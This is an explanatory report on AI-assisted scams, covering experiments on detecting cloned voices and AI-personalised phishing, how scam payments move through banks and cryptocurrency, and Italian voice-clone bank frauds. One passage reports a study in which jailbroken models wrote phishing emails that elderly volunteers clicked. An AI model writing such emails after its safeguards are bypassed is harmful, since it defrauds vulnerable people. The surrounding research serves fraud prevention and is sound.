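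Listeners did little better at deciding whether a voice was human. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, they recognised clones as AI-generated 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. This may be partly because the researchers removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which could have made the real people sound less natural. In all three tests of whether a voice was real, listeners also mistook at least a quarter of the real voices for AI, so someone who hangs up on every voice that sounds slightly artificial will hang up on some real relatives.

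Practice doesn't seem to help people detect AI-generated voices much. In an older experiment with English and Mandarin speech, listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech but didn't make them better at identifying it.

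None of these experiments used a scam script, but Bhatti and colleagues played 22 listeners 16 clips of the opening of a scam call. The listeners correctly identified the voice as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that AI voices sound more human than people, because the clips contained just two AI voices and two human ones. The human speakers were volunteers reading from a script, who may have sounded stiff. The AI voices were generic, not imitations of particular people. Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' experiments judged 40 generic AI voices to be human only about 40% of the time.

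Some differences between a real call and a listening test make a cloned voice harder to detect, and others make it easier. Most people who pick up the phone aren't wondering whether the caller is a machine, and a frightened grandmother isn't concentrating on the audio quality. But she knows her grandson's voice, whereas 78% of the judgments in Tang and Groh's data came from listeners who hadn't correctly named the first speaker. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people are better at matching voices they know. The best evidence about cloned relatives would come from testing people with clones of their own relatives' voices, but these large experiments used public figures and strangers.

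LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over and found that they often rely on people they trust to help them detect scams. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice exploits this habit by pretending to be one of those people. But a grandparent who hangs up and calls the grandson on his usual number can discover the scam, however convincing the clone is.

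A voice can also seem trustworthy without sounding human. Lavan and colleagues had listeners rate how trustworthy each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, before the listeners knew that some were artificial. Generic AI voices averaged 57.9 and real voices 53.8, even though the same listeners later judged the AI voices to be human only half as often as the real ones. Ratings for cloned voices did not differ significantly from those for real voices. However, these were first impressions of a stranger reading a sentence about rainbows, and sending bail money requires much more trust.

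### Do AI-written emails get more clicks?

Email allows a more realistic test, because researchers can send a fake scam message to people at work and count how many fall for it. A phishing email pretends to come from a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link and perhaps enter a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. A click shows that the email both looked real and got the reader to act, but it is still several steps away from a loss.

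People clicked on phishing emails before language models could write them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020. The employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and, in the campaigns that asked for login details, supplied them 3.0% of the time.

The best-known figure for AI is much higher. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated spear phishing emails, compared with 54% for human experts' emails and 12% for a control group's. The journal article's percentages had already appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The experiment had 101 participants in four groups, so each percentage is based on only about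 25 people.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial at a German university with 7,741 employees. For the AI-personalised emails, software searched the web for each person's address, and small language models turned the results into a profile and then an email. For comparison, a phishing researcher wrote 100 emails from the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each.

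| Type of email | Delivered | Share of delivered emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

AI made no real difference to generic emails. Its advantage came from cheap personalisation, which Czybik and colleagues say almost tripled the click rate. They report that 10.0% of the AI-personalised emails sent were clicked.

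That ratio is probably too high, because the groups differed. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and just under 6% of them clicked on average. Compared with that group, people who received AI-personalised emails clicked about 1.8 times as often. This is a rough estimate because the subgroups are small, but it suggests a smaller effect than "almost tripled".

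The researcher's emails drew clicks more than twice as often as the AI's, but each click took about 29 minutes of expert work. The AI's emails cost 3 cents each, or about 30 cents per click, so a scammer might still prefer them.

Staff probably clicked less often because the university had warned them to expect a phishing exercise and trains them regularly, and because the models were much weaker than those a scammer could use today. The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through. This would have raised the click rates, though perhaps not by much, because when the researchers tested the filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one.

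The experiments had mixed results on whether AI is more persuasive than people. AI did better than Gressel and colleagues' newly trained staff, matched Heiding and colleagues' experts, and did worse than the specialist in Germany. Each experiment used different models and human opponents. Click rates also vary so much between workplaces that employees clicked more often on ordinary phishing before 2020 than the German staff did on emails personalised by AI. Therefore, only comparisons within a single experiment reveal much about how persuasive AI is.

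### When personal details backfire

More information about a target doesn't always make a better email. In the German trial, people with little public information clicked on 12.7% of the AI-personalised emails and those with a moderate amount clicked on 12.1%, but those with the most clicked on only 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reworded long profiles more heavily and dropped specific details. People with large public profiles may also be more used to unsolicited email.

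Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested the effect of personal details more directly. They asked 180 American workers for their job titles, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project, then had a language model write phishing emails using different amounts of this information. When an email mentioned only the workplace, participants said they would click 31.9% of the time. With all the details, this rose to 43.0%. Participants knew the emails were fake, and no link worked, so these figures measure stated intent and aren't comparable with the 10% who really clicked in Germany.

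Participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages. Participants found an email believable when it described their work accurately and suspicious when it made mistakes. One became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because the job didn't involve any. Francia and colleagues' model used details that the targets had supplied, so a scammer who relies on web searches would presumably make more mistakes of this kind.

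### From a click or a phone call to a payment

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers in California, each of whom received between one and three. Twelve people (11%) clicked on one email each, or 4.5% of the 268 emails sent. The results show that the models' safety training had failed to prevent them from writing phishing emails that worked. They don't show that AI made the emails more effective, because there was no comparison group that received emails written by people. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

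Many people who click on a phishing email go no further. In the workplace experiment described in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 87 of 684 recipients (12.7%) clicked on AI-written emails and 35 (5.1%) entered data, which a scammer would still have to turn into money. The choice of story also mattered a great deal. Of two emails written by a model, one on a timely subject drew 40 clicks from 227 people, while one on a common phishing theme drew a single click from 216.

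*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) reports an experiment in voice phishing, or "vishing", in which an AI system phoned volunteers and tried to get sensitive information from them. The volunteers didn't know the caller was a machine or why it was calling. Each successive group received a stronger warning about giving information to strangers. According to Bhatti and colleagues, the system obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. But for ethical reasons the researchers had given the volunteers made-up information to use, so no real accounts were at risk. People may be more careless with made-up details than with their own, and giving away a detail is a smaller step than sending money.

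One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam. The scammer had convinced him, and the payment failed only because his bank declined it.

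## How does the money move, and who sees it?

The physician's bank stopped his payment before it left his account. If the bank hadn't, other firms would have handled the money, and most of them would have known less about him and had less time to act.

Helen's largest payment, the $85,000 she sent to Daniel's fake trading site, passes through most of the kinds of firm that can handle a scam payment. Her bank pays the exchange, and the exchange sends tokens to the scammers' wallet. The scammers pool them with other victims' money and sell the pool to a laundering broker, who swaps criminals' cryptocurrency for spendable money, minus a commission. The broker, or a later buyer, then has to sell the tokens too.

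| Stage | Firm that could act | What it can see | What it can do | How long it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the exchange | Helen's bank | Her identity, years of history, the amount, the exchange's name | Question her, delay, refuse, report | Until it sends the money, plus a few days if the transfer is a kind it can recall |
| Purchase and sending of tokens | The exchange | Her identity, a few weeks of history, the amount, the destination address | Question her, delay, refuse, report | Until it sends the tokens |
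| Scammers' wallet and pooling | The stablecoin issuer | Addresses and amounts, but no names | Freeze the tokens | As long as the money stays in that token |
| Sale to a broker | The messaging app or marketplace where they deal | Adverts and user accounts | Close the accounts, report | As long as they keep using it |
| Sale for ordinary money | An exchange, then a bank | The seller's stated identity and, for the exchange, the tokens' history | Question the seller, delay, refuse, freeze, report | Until the seller withdraws the money |

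### What the bank and the exchange each miss

Helen's bank is in the best position to notice a change in her behaviour. It has seen her pay the same exchange $500, $4,500 and $25,000, and she now wants to send $85,000, nearly everything she has left. But the bank doesn't know about Daniel, and the payee looks safe. *Comunicazione dell’8 giugno 2026* (2026), a notice to banks from Italy's financial intelligence unit (UIF), lists a mismatch between the payee's name and the real account holder's as a warning sign. Helen's payment wouldn't trigger that warning, because the account at the exchange is her own.

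The exchange checked Helen's identity when she joined, but she has been a customer for only a few weeks, so it can't tell whether $85,000 is her life savings or a small part of them. It can see the address she is sending the tokens to and, because the ledger is public, look up what else that address has received. A tracing company may already have marked the address as part of a scam. The exchange can then warn her or refuse to send the tokens. It is the last firm on the route that knows who she is and can still keep the money from the scammers.

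So the bank may know that the payment is unusual for Helen, and the exchange may know that the destination is suspicious, but neither knows both facts unless one tells the other. The UIF urges Italian firms that handle parts of the same activity to share information as far as the law allows. It also says that firms report suspicious payments better when their own fraud and anti-money-laundering teams work together, which suggests that some firms don't even combine the information they already have.

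Crypto ATMs split the information further. These machines take cash and send cryptocurrency to an address the customer supplies. If Helen had used one, her bank would have seen only a cash withdrawal. The operator would have seen the cash and the address, but perhaps little about Helen beyond a phone number or an identity card, and would have had minutes to decide whether to allow the transfer. The operator's best clue might have been repeated visits, since depositing $85,000 in notes would probably take many.

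### What happens after the tokens leave the exchange

Some victims first send their tokens to a wallet of their own. No firm runs such a wallet, so nobody can question or refuse the next transfer. Helen sent her tokens straight from the exchange to the scammers.

From then on, the stablecoin's issuer is usually the only firm that can freeze the money. Issuers usually do so when police or a court asks, so someone has to recognise the scam and report it first. Helen doesn't realise anything is wrong until the site demands a tax, and by then her earlier payments may have moved several times. If she had bought bitcoin, which has no issuer, nobody could have frozen it in the scammers' wallet.

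Scammers who receive other cryptocurrencies have a reason to swap them for stablecoins, which hold their value while the scammers arrange a sale. This fits Griffin and Mei's finding that the money mostly leaves the network as Tether. The swaps help investigators because they put the money back in a form that a company can freeze.

When scammers pool payments from many victims at one address, one victim's report can help investigators find the others and warn exchanges not to send more money there. But pooling also makes it harder to tell whose money is whose. Suppose 20 victims each lost $50,000 and the issuer freezes $300,000 of the $1 million pool. The ledger shows that all 20 paid in, but not who owns the frozen money. A court might give each victim 30 cents on the dollar, or it might favour those whose money arrived last.

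### The same payment through a money mule

Daniel could instead have asked Helen to transfer the $85,000 to a bank account he said belonged to his broker. The account would really have belonged to a money mule. Two banks would have seen the payment, and each would have known its own customer.

Helen's bank would have noticed a payee she had never paid before. The mule's bank would have seen a large sum arrive in an account where it probably looked out of place. According to the UIF, mules' accounts are often new, and the holders are often young, unemployed or retired. The money usually leaves the same day or within a few days, for other accounts (some abroad), cryptocurrency, gambling, goods or cash. Until then, the mule's bank can hold the balance and ask the customer to explain it.

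That may give the bank very little time. The UIF has seen criminals use instant payments to get around checks, and finds that suspicious activity often clusters around holidays and weekends. A victim's bank seldom gets money back when it requests a return from a mule's account. The mule may also be impossible to find or unwilling to cooperate.

Banks can't block every account that fills and empties quickly, because many honest people spend their wages soon after receiving them. The UIF tells banks that emptying an account is not in itself a sign of a mule. It also wants fewer reports that banks file just to protect themselves. Reports it linked to fraud rose from just over 9,000 in 2021 to more than 30,000 in 2025. Some of that increase may come from banks reporting more readily, so it doesn't measure the growth of fraud. The UIF asks banks to report before they carry out a payment, particularly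 a large one, because a later report can help an investigation but may come too late to help the victim.

Following money through banks is slow because each bank sees only its own part of the route. If the $85,000 passes through five banks in four countries, investigators have to ask one bank where the money went before they know which bank to ask next. On a public ledger, anyone can follow the money from address to address within minutes, but the ledger doesn't show who controls each address.

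### Why tracing is not recovery

The ledger that makes Helen's payment final also preserves the evidence, because neither she nor the scammers can erase an entry. Years later, an investigator can start from the address on the fake trading site and find every transfer that followed, with its size and time.

Griffin and Mei traced romance-baiting payments in this way. Tracing companies label addresses. If an investigator deposits a little money at an exchange, for example, the address that receives it must belong to that exchange. Analysts can also group addresses. When several of them jointly fund one bitcoin payment, the same person probably controls them all, though this inference can be wrong.

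The trail on the ledger usually ends when the money reaches an exchange, because exchanges pool their customers' cryptocurrency and keep separate records of who owns what. The police then have to ask the exchange who made the deposit. That customer may be a mule, or somebody who opened the account with false documents.

Some money never reaches an exchange that checks identities. The UIF says that many kinds of cryptocurrency are traceable in principle, but that self-run wallets, exchanges that don't identify their customers, and services that obscure the links between payments make it hard to follow the money and find the culprits.

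Even if the police trace Helen's money to an exact address, they can't move it without the keys. They need the scammer to give up the keys, an issuer to freeze the tokens, or an exchange to receive the money and hold it. Then a court usually has to decide who gets it back, and the firm, the suspect and the victim may be in three different countries. The UIF notes that financial intelligence units can contact each other before the slower process of judicial assistance begins. In 2025, it received over 50% more requests from Italian courts and police to trace and recover criminal money abroad than in 2024.

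### How large is the laundering business?

Chainalysis estimates that launderers received at least $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020 (Howcroft, 2026, *Criminals used crypto to launder $82 billion in dirty money, report finds*). The total covers all crime, so only part of it came from scams. About a fifth, $16.1 billion, went through Chinese-language networks using nearly 1,800 wallets (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*). That is an average of around $44 million a day, or $9 million per wallet over the year.

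These estimates are very uncertain. The US Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites both Chainalysis's figure for the Chinese-language networks and one from TRM, another tracing company, which found that the networks had processed over $100 billion. TRM's figure for these networks alone is larger than Chainalysis's total for all cryptocurrency laundering. Each company decides for itself which addresses belong to launderers, and it may count a sum more than once if the money passes through several of the launderers' wallets.

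The networks advertise openly in Telegram groups and rely on "guarantee" platforms, marketplaces that offer escrow, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. The marketplace holds one side's money until the other side delivers, which lets criminals who don't trust each other do business. It sees the deal and could stop it, but it makes its money from letting such deals go through.

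A shift from exchanges to these networks would make cash-outs harder to stop, because centralised exchanges can freeze criminal money. Unchained's *Chinese Language Networks Now Power a Fifth of Crypto Money Laundering* reports that criminal money flowing to the networks has grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than criminal money flowing to centralised exchanges. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the networks had only a handful of active wallets a few years ago and almost any growth from such a small base produces an enormous ratio. It doesn't show that the networks now handle more criminal money than exchanges do. Brokers also need somewhere to sell the tokens they buy, so some may reach an exchange later under another person's name.

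Governments and platforms have begun to act against the business. Telegram shut down the marketplace channels of Huione, a Cambodian group, in May 2025, and the US Treasury cut the group off from the American financial system that October. Chainalysis has linked more than $49 billion in cryptocurrency transactions to Huione, according to Coinspeaker's *Chainalysis*. The same article reports that China prosecuted 3,032 people in cryptocurrency laundering cases in 2024, and that South Korean customs officers broke up a $102 million ring in January 2026. By Chainalysis's figures, the Chinese-language networks process $102 million in under two and a half days.

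### Fideuram: €95 million and three kinds of outcome

In February 2026, scammers tricked Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, into sending €95 million abroad. The scammers used AI, and by the end the fraud also involved cryptocurrency. Most public information about the case comes from the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which broke the story, and from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

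Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas deal because technical problems supposedly prevented Intesa from making the payments itself. A caller posing as a lawyer the chairman knew personally then confirmed the request. The chairman thought he recognised the voice, but the scammers had cloned it, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). Emails that appeared to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details, and the chairman asked the finance director to make the transfers. Most of the money went to China and Hong Kong. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February.

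Fideuram was both the victim and the victim's bank, so it had the first chance to stop the payments. The amount may not have looked odd. Il Post says sums of this size are normal for such deals, and €95 million is about 0.02% of the €450 billion that Fideuram manages. The instruction also came from the bank's chairman. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had left, and Fideuram had to ask other banks for help.

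| Part of the money | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Just over €40 million | A bank in China blocked it and sent it back |
| €13 million | Italian and Portuguese prosecutors found it in a Portuguese bank, and an Italian judge ordered its seizure |
| About €36 million | Scammers converted it into cryptocurrency, and it is still missing |
| Up to €6 million | No published account explains it |

The last row is there because the published figures don't add up. Reuters gives roughly €53 million recovered and some €36 million missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million Fideuram sent unaccounted for. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports that Fideuram recovered €59 million, which would close the gap, though the newspaper may have just subtracted 36 from 95. La Stampa puts the loss at €39.5 million. Fideuram's accounts for the first half of 2026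 include a €38 million charge outside ordinary business, up from zero a year earlier. *La Verità* links this charge to the fraud in an article excerpted in Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026). The loss was probably between €36 million and €42 million, or 38% to 44% of what Fideuram sent.

The Chinese bank returned its share immediately, according to Il Post. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026) reports that the seizure in Portugal came in May, about three months after the transfers. The seizure required a criminal complaint, prosecutors in Milan and Lisbon, and Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together. Reuters' sources count the seized money as recovered, although seizure alone doesn't return it to Fideuram's accounts.

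Reuters' sources say nobody has traced the missing money, but investigators seem to have followed some of it. A *Corriere della Sera* article excerpted in Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026) describes €4 million that went through accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then a Canadian money-transfer platform, and finally into two bitcoin wallets. Investigators link the wallets to a 48-year-old suspect, but they don't know whether he exists under that name. Several financial firms held the money while it could still be blocked, but now that it is in bitcoin, no issuer can freeze it.

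According to il Giornale, the authorities are sending requests to several countries, hoping to reach the cryptocurrency before the scammers turn it into ordinary money. If the scammers try to sell the bitcoin through an exchange that knows which wallets to watch for, the exchange can hold it when it arrives.

Recovering the money may have depended on when banks acted, as well as on whether it was converted to cryptocurrency. The scammers presumably moved whatever they could, and the €40 million may have stayed in China only because a bank blocked it in time. If nobody stopped the €36 million while it was passing through banks, the failure came before the conversion, which then made the money much harder to recover.

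Milan prosecutors are investigating two similar frauds, and banks recovered part of the money in each. In May 2026, a manager at another bank authorised about €24 million in payments after scammers used a cloned voice. The money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and some turned up in Barcelona, according to il Giornale. A smaller bank lost about €2 million, some of which the authorities recovered in Croatia. The newspaper doesn't report how much either bank got back.

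### Moratti: nearly €1 million in a Dutch account

A year before the Fideuram fraud, Massimo Moratti, former owner of the football club Inter Milan, lost nearly €1 million to scammers who imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister. Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025) describes calls that seemed to come from government offices in Rome. The false minister asked for money to free kidnapped journalists and said the government couldn't openly pay. Moratti made two payments, believing the Bank of Italy would reimburse him.

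Within about a week of his complaint, police found the money in the Netherlands and froze all of it, though officials had expected it to be hard to recover. Espansione TV's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025) later reported that €980,000 was on its way back to him through cooperation between banks.

Moratti's money was still in the banking system when police looked for it, in accounts with named holders. Two Dutch men came under investigation, one of them with a serious record of drug offences, according to ANSA, the Italian news agency. They may have been mules or had a larger part in the fraud. The scammers hadn't moved the money on, perhaps because they were still trying to get more. They had asked Moratti for almost another €1 million, but he reported them instead.

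## Why might a large transfer be easier to stop than a small one?

Moratti's scammers persuaded him to send nearly €1 million, then lost it because it was still in a Dutch bank when the police looked for it. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that thieves who break into bank accounts face a similar difficulty, because stealing a bank password is easy compared with turning it into money they can keep.

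### Why a password thief needs a mule

Suppose a bank let anyone with a password send money in a way that nobody could trace or reverse. A dishonest customer could send $10,000 to a secret account of her own, tell the bank that a thief had sent it, and claim a refund. Regulation E would require the bank to refund her unless it could show that she was involved, so she would double her money. Banks offer these refunds and stay in business, so Florêncio and Herley infer that banks don't allow such payments. A payment must be either reversible by the bank or hard for the customer to deny making.

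Banks tie irreversible payments to a person so that customers can't easily deny making them. Anyone who sends money through Western Union or buys a cashier's check must show identification and sign in person. A cash machine requires a card and a PIN, and usually has a camera. European banks have the same reason to be careful, because a ruling reported in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent.

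A stolen password lets a thief make only payments that a bank can reverse. The thief could get around this by sending the money to an account opened under a false name and withdrawing it. In 2012 that meant forging documents and visiting a branch, and banks soon froze accounts that received stolen money. If each account took five transfers before it was frozen, the thief would need one false account for every five victims. Opening false accounts is probably easier now, if Socure is right that a deepfake can get a scammer an account for about $20.

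The usual alternative is a money mule. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to a mule, who believes the transfer is part of a work-from-home job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief $8,100 by a method that can't be reversed. When the account holder complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule.

| | Before anyone discovers the theft | After the refund and reversal |
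|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Florêncio and Herley say the thief really steals from the mule, because the thief's gain equals the mule's loss. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank has to absorb the debt. Letting a customer send money irreversibly soon after receiving it is therefore a bit like lending to that customer, as they put it in their earlier paper on mules. The bank risks more when the sum is large and the customer is poor. Florêncio and Herley suggest banks recover about 30% of such debts, which would leave a bank $5,670 short on this debt.

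### Are mules really the bottleneck?

If mules are scarce, stealing more passwords won't produce many more thefts. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco report that stolen logins could outnumber those the available mules could handle by as much as 10,000 to one. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime and says he has interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handle a single transfer. Researchers watching one network of infected computers saw it collect 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, emptying all those accounts would take as many mules.

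Florêncio and Herley also point to the price of stolen passwords, though this is weak evidence of a shortage of mules. If a seller offers the login for a $5,000 account for $5, the seller presumably can't get the $5,000 out. But Florêncio and Herley say that nobody has published an observation of such a sale going through. In 2009 they also explained the low prices differently, arguing that these markets contained so many cheats that buyers wouldn't pay much for anything.

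They have more direct evidence from Krebs's reporting on five thefts in which banks blocked or reversed much of the money:

| Victim | Stolen | Blocked or reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Title Services | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | 90% |
| Experi-Metal | $1,900,000 | $1,340,000 | 71% |
| Hillary Machinery | $801,495 | $600,000 | 75% |
| MECA | $217,000 | $147,000 | 68% |
| United Way of Massachusetts Bay | $110,000 | $110,000 | 100% |

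Together the banks stopped or recovered about $4 million of $5 million. But Krebs disagreed with the paper's conclusions in a comment on *Money Mules, Not Customers, The Real Victims of Bank Fraud*, Threatpost's news article about the paper. According to the blogger jabenninghoff, in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, Krebs objected that the main victims of stolen banking passwords are small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear the losses themselves. jabenninghoff thinks it fair to criticise the paper for citing transfers that banks reversed and leaving out the ones they couldn't.

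All five victims in the table were organisations, so Regulation E didn't protect them. Unless a bank chose to compensate them, the victims therefore bore most of the roughly $1 million that the banks failed to recover. Five cases are also too few to establish a typical recovery rate, since Krebs had covered dozens of these thefts on his own site by that summer (Krebs on Security, 2012). Small firms in the United States remained exposed long afterwards. In WFDD's *When Cyber Fraud Hits Businesses, Banks May Not Offer Protection*, the owner of a one-person travel company describes losing over $14,000 and getting nothing from his bank.

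Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to consumers and estimate the business problem separately. The United States had 1.25 million firms with between 10 and 1,000 employees, so if thieves took $10,000 a year from 1% of them, the total would be $125 million. Krebs's objection is a good reply to the claim that mules bear the losses. It is weaker against the claim that thieves struggle to get money out, because the thieves in these five cases lost most of what they had taken.

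### When the victim does the mule's job

Now suppose Helen sends $9,000 in tokens to Daniel's fake trading site. The scammers gain the $9,000 she loses, and discovering the fraud doesn't change that. There is no mule to pay or blame. Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on an account holder who can truthfully say that someone else made the payment, but Helen made this one herself.

Helen would also pass the checks that banks use for irreversible payments. Appearing in person, showing identification and confirming by phone would all show that she is making the payment herself. Florêncio and Herley mention a Chase form that asked customers to declare that they weren't forwarding money for a third party. A mule would have to lie or misunderstand the question, but Helen could sign it honestly because she thinks she is investing.

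Payments like hers now account for most of the money lost to fraud in European bank transfers. According to a December 2025 report by the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority, scammers who manipulated the payer took 74% of these losses in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. In card fraud, by contrast, the criminal issued the payment order for over 90% of the money lost. Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore covers most card fraud but only a minority of transfer fraud.

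Some scammers who deceive the payer still need mules. Bressler's *FBI Releases Its 2025 Internet Crime Report* notes that cryptocurrency was the main way of laundering money from investment scams, while wire transfers were the main route in business email compromise, where a scammer imitates a supplier, lawyer or executive and gives false payment details. The victim expects to pay into a company's bank account, and would probably be suspicious if the lawyer handling a house purchase asked for stablecoins.

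An FBI case from 2025 illustrates the risk scammers take when they reuse somebody else's account, even if the victims authorise the payments. In March, an elderly buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to what seemed to be a title company, and the FBI got the receiving bank to freeze the account. Its owner was the victim of another scam, and those scammers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and asked the Oregon bank to check the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the Oregon bank recalled the wire.

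Cryptocurrency has made moving stolen money easier for password thieves too. According to Particle News' *FBI Warns Bank Impersonation Account Takeovers Have Cost $262 Million in 2025*, they quickly wire it to accounts linked to cryptocurrency wallets. They still need an account to receive the wire, but they no longer need someone to go to a Western Union counter.

### What changes as the amount grows?

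Florêncio and Herley assume that nearly everyone would notice a missing $1,000 but might not notice a missing $10. This makes sense for theft, but it doesn't explain why a large payment to a scammer should be easier to stop than a small one. Helen knows that $85,000 has left her account, but she hasn't noticed the fraud. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% didn't know they were being scammed.

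A large payment can attract other people's attention, though, because the victim often has to raise the money first. The same FBI operation reached one man before he withdrew $750,000 from his retirement account, a woman about to sell her house to invest $500,000, and another victim trying to borrow $400,000. A pension provider, an estate agent or a lender might ask what the money was for, which nobody does for a $70 payment.

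Large payments are also more worth reviewing, because a bank employee needs about as long to question a customer about $70 as about $85,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $20, one flagged payment in 200 is a scam, and reviewers stop half the scams they examine. The bank would then spend $8,000 on 400 reviews to stop one scam payment, so reviews would save more than they cost only for payments above $8,000.

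If an automated check costs 5 cents and works as well as a manual one, 400 checks cost $20, and checking almost every payment becomes worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the honest customers whose payments the software blocks, and there may be many of them. It also counts money saved for the victim as a benefit to the bank, which may have little reason to spend money preventing losses it doesn't have to cover.

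A large payment also stands out more in some accounts than in others. Florêncio and Herley compare PayPal, which 40% of phishing sites imitated in 2007, with the four largest American financial firms by assets, which together attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks despite holding far more money. Customers rarely move savings out of an investment account, so a sudden withdrawal looks odd, whereas PayPal exists to let strangers pay each other. If this explanation is right, scammers avoid accounts where a payment would look unusual, which depends on how the account is normally used as well as on the amount.

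### Which rules depend on size?

American banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals above $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. That limit dates from 1970 and still applied in July 2026, when members of Congress from both parties urged FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Representative Warren Davidson and others had made the same request in a letter a month earlier, in which they said that complying with the wider anti-money-laundering rules costs $59 billion a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

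Thieves pay attention to the limit. Florêncio and Herley say that transfers to mules were most often just under $10,000. A rule about cash matters here because the mule's next step is to withdraw the money in cash. Krebs on Security (2019) quotes the kind of message recruiters sent, which told the mule to make the withdrawal and wire the money in equal parts to three people in Eastern Europe.

The rule does much less to protect Helen, who sends her $85,000 electronically. If she used a crypto ATM, her bank would have to report the withdrawal but could still give her the cash. Investigators also learn little from reports triggered by size alone. Anthony, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that banks file the vast majority of their reports because a customer exceeded the $10,000 limit, which was enough to buy two Corvettes when it first applied.

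Payment firms in Europe can skip an identity check on small online payments. They normally have to apply strong customer authentication, which means asking for two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards, lets them skip this for an online payment of up to €30, provided that earlier payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Britain's version, set out in the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021), put the limit for one payment at £25.

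These limits will probably change, because new technical standards under the EU's planned payment rules will adjust the exemptions (A&L Goodbody, *PSD3 and PSR*). EU governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), and the European Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

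Criminals may already be using the exemption. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, compared with €2,155 for a fraudulent bank transfer, and the ECB and the European Banking Authority suggest that card thieves may keep payments small to avoid detection or authentication. However, €76 is about twice the average card payment and well above the €30 limit, so the exemption can't explain all card fraud. The exemption also makes little difference to the patio scam. A buyer who wants the furniture will gladly enter a code to pay for delivery, since the check confirms who is paying, not whether the seller is honest.

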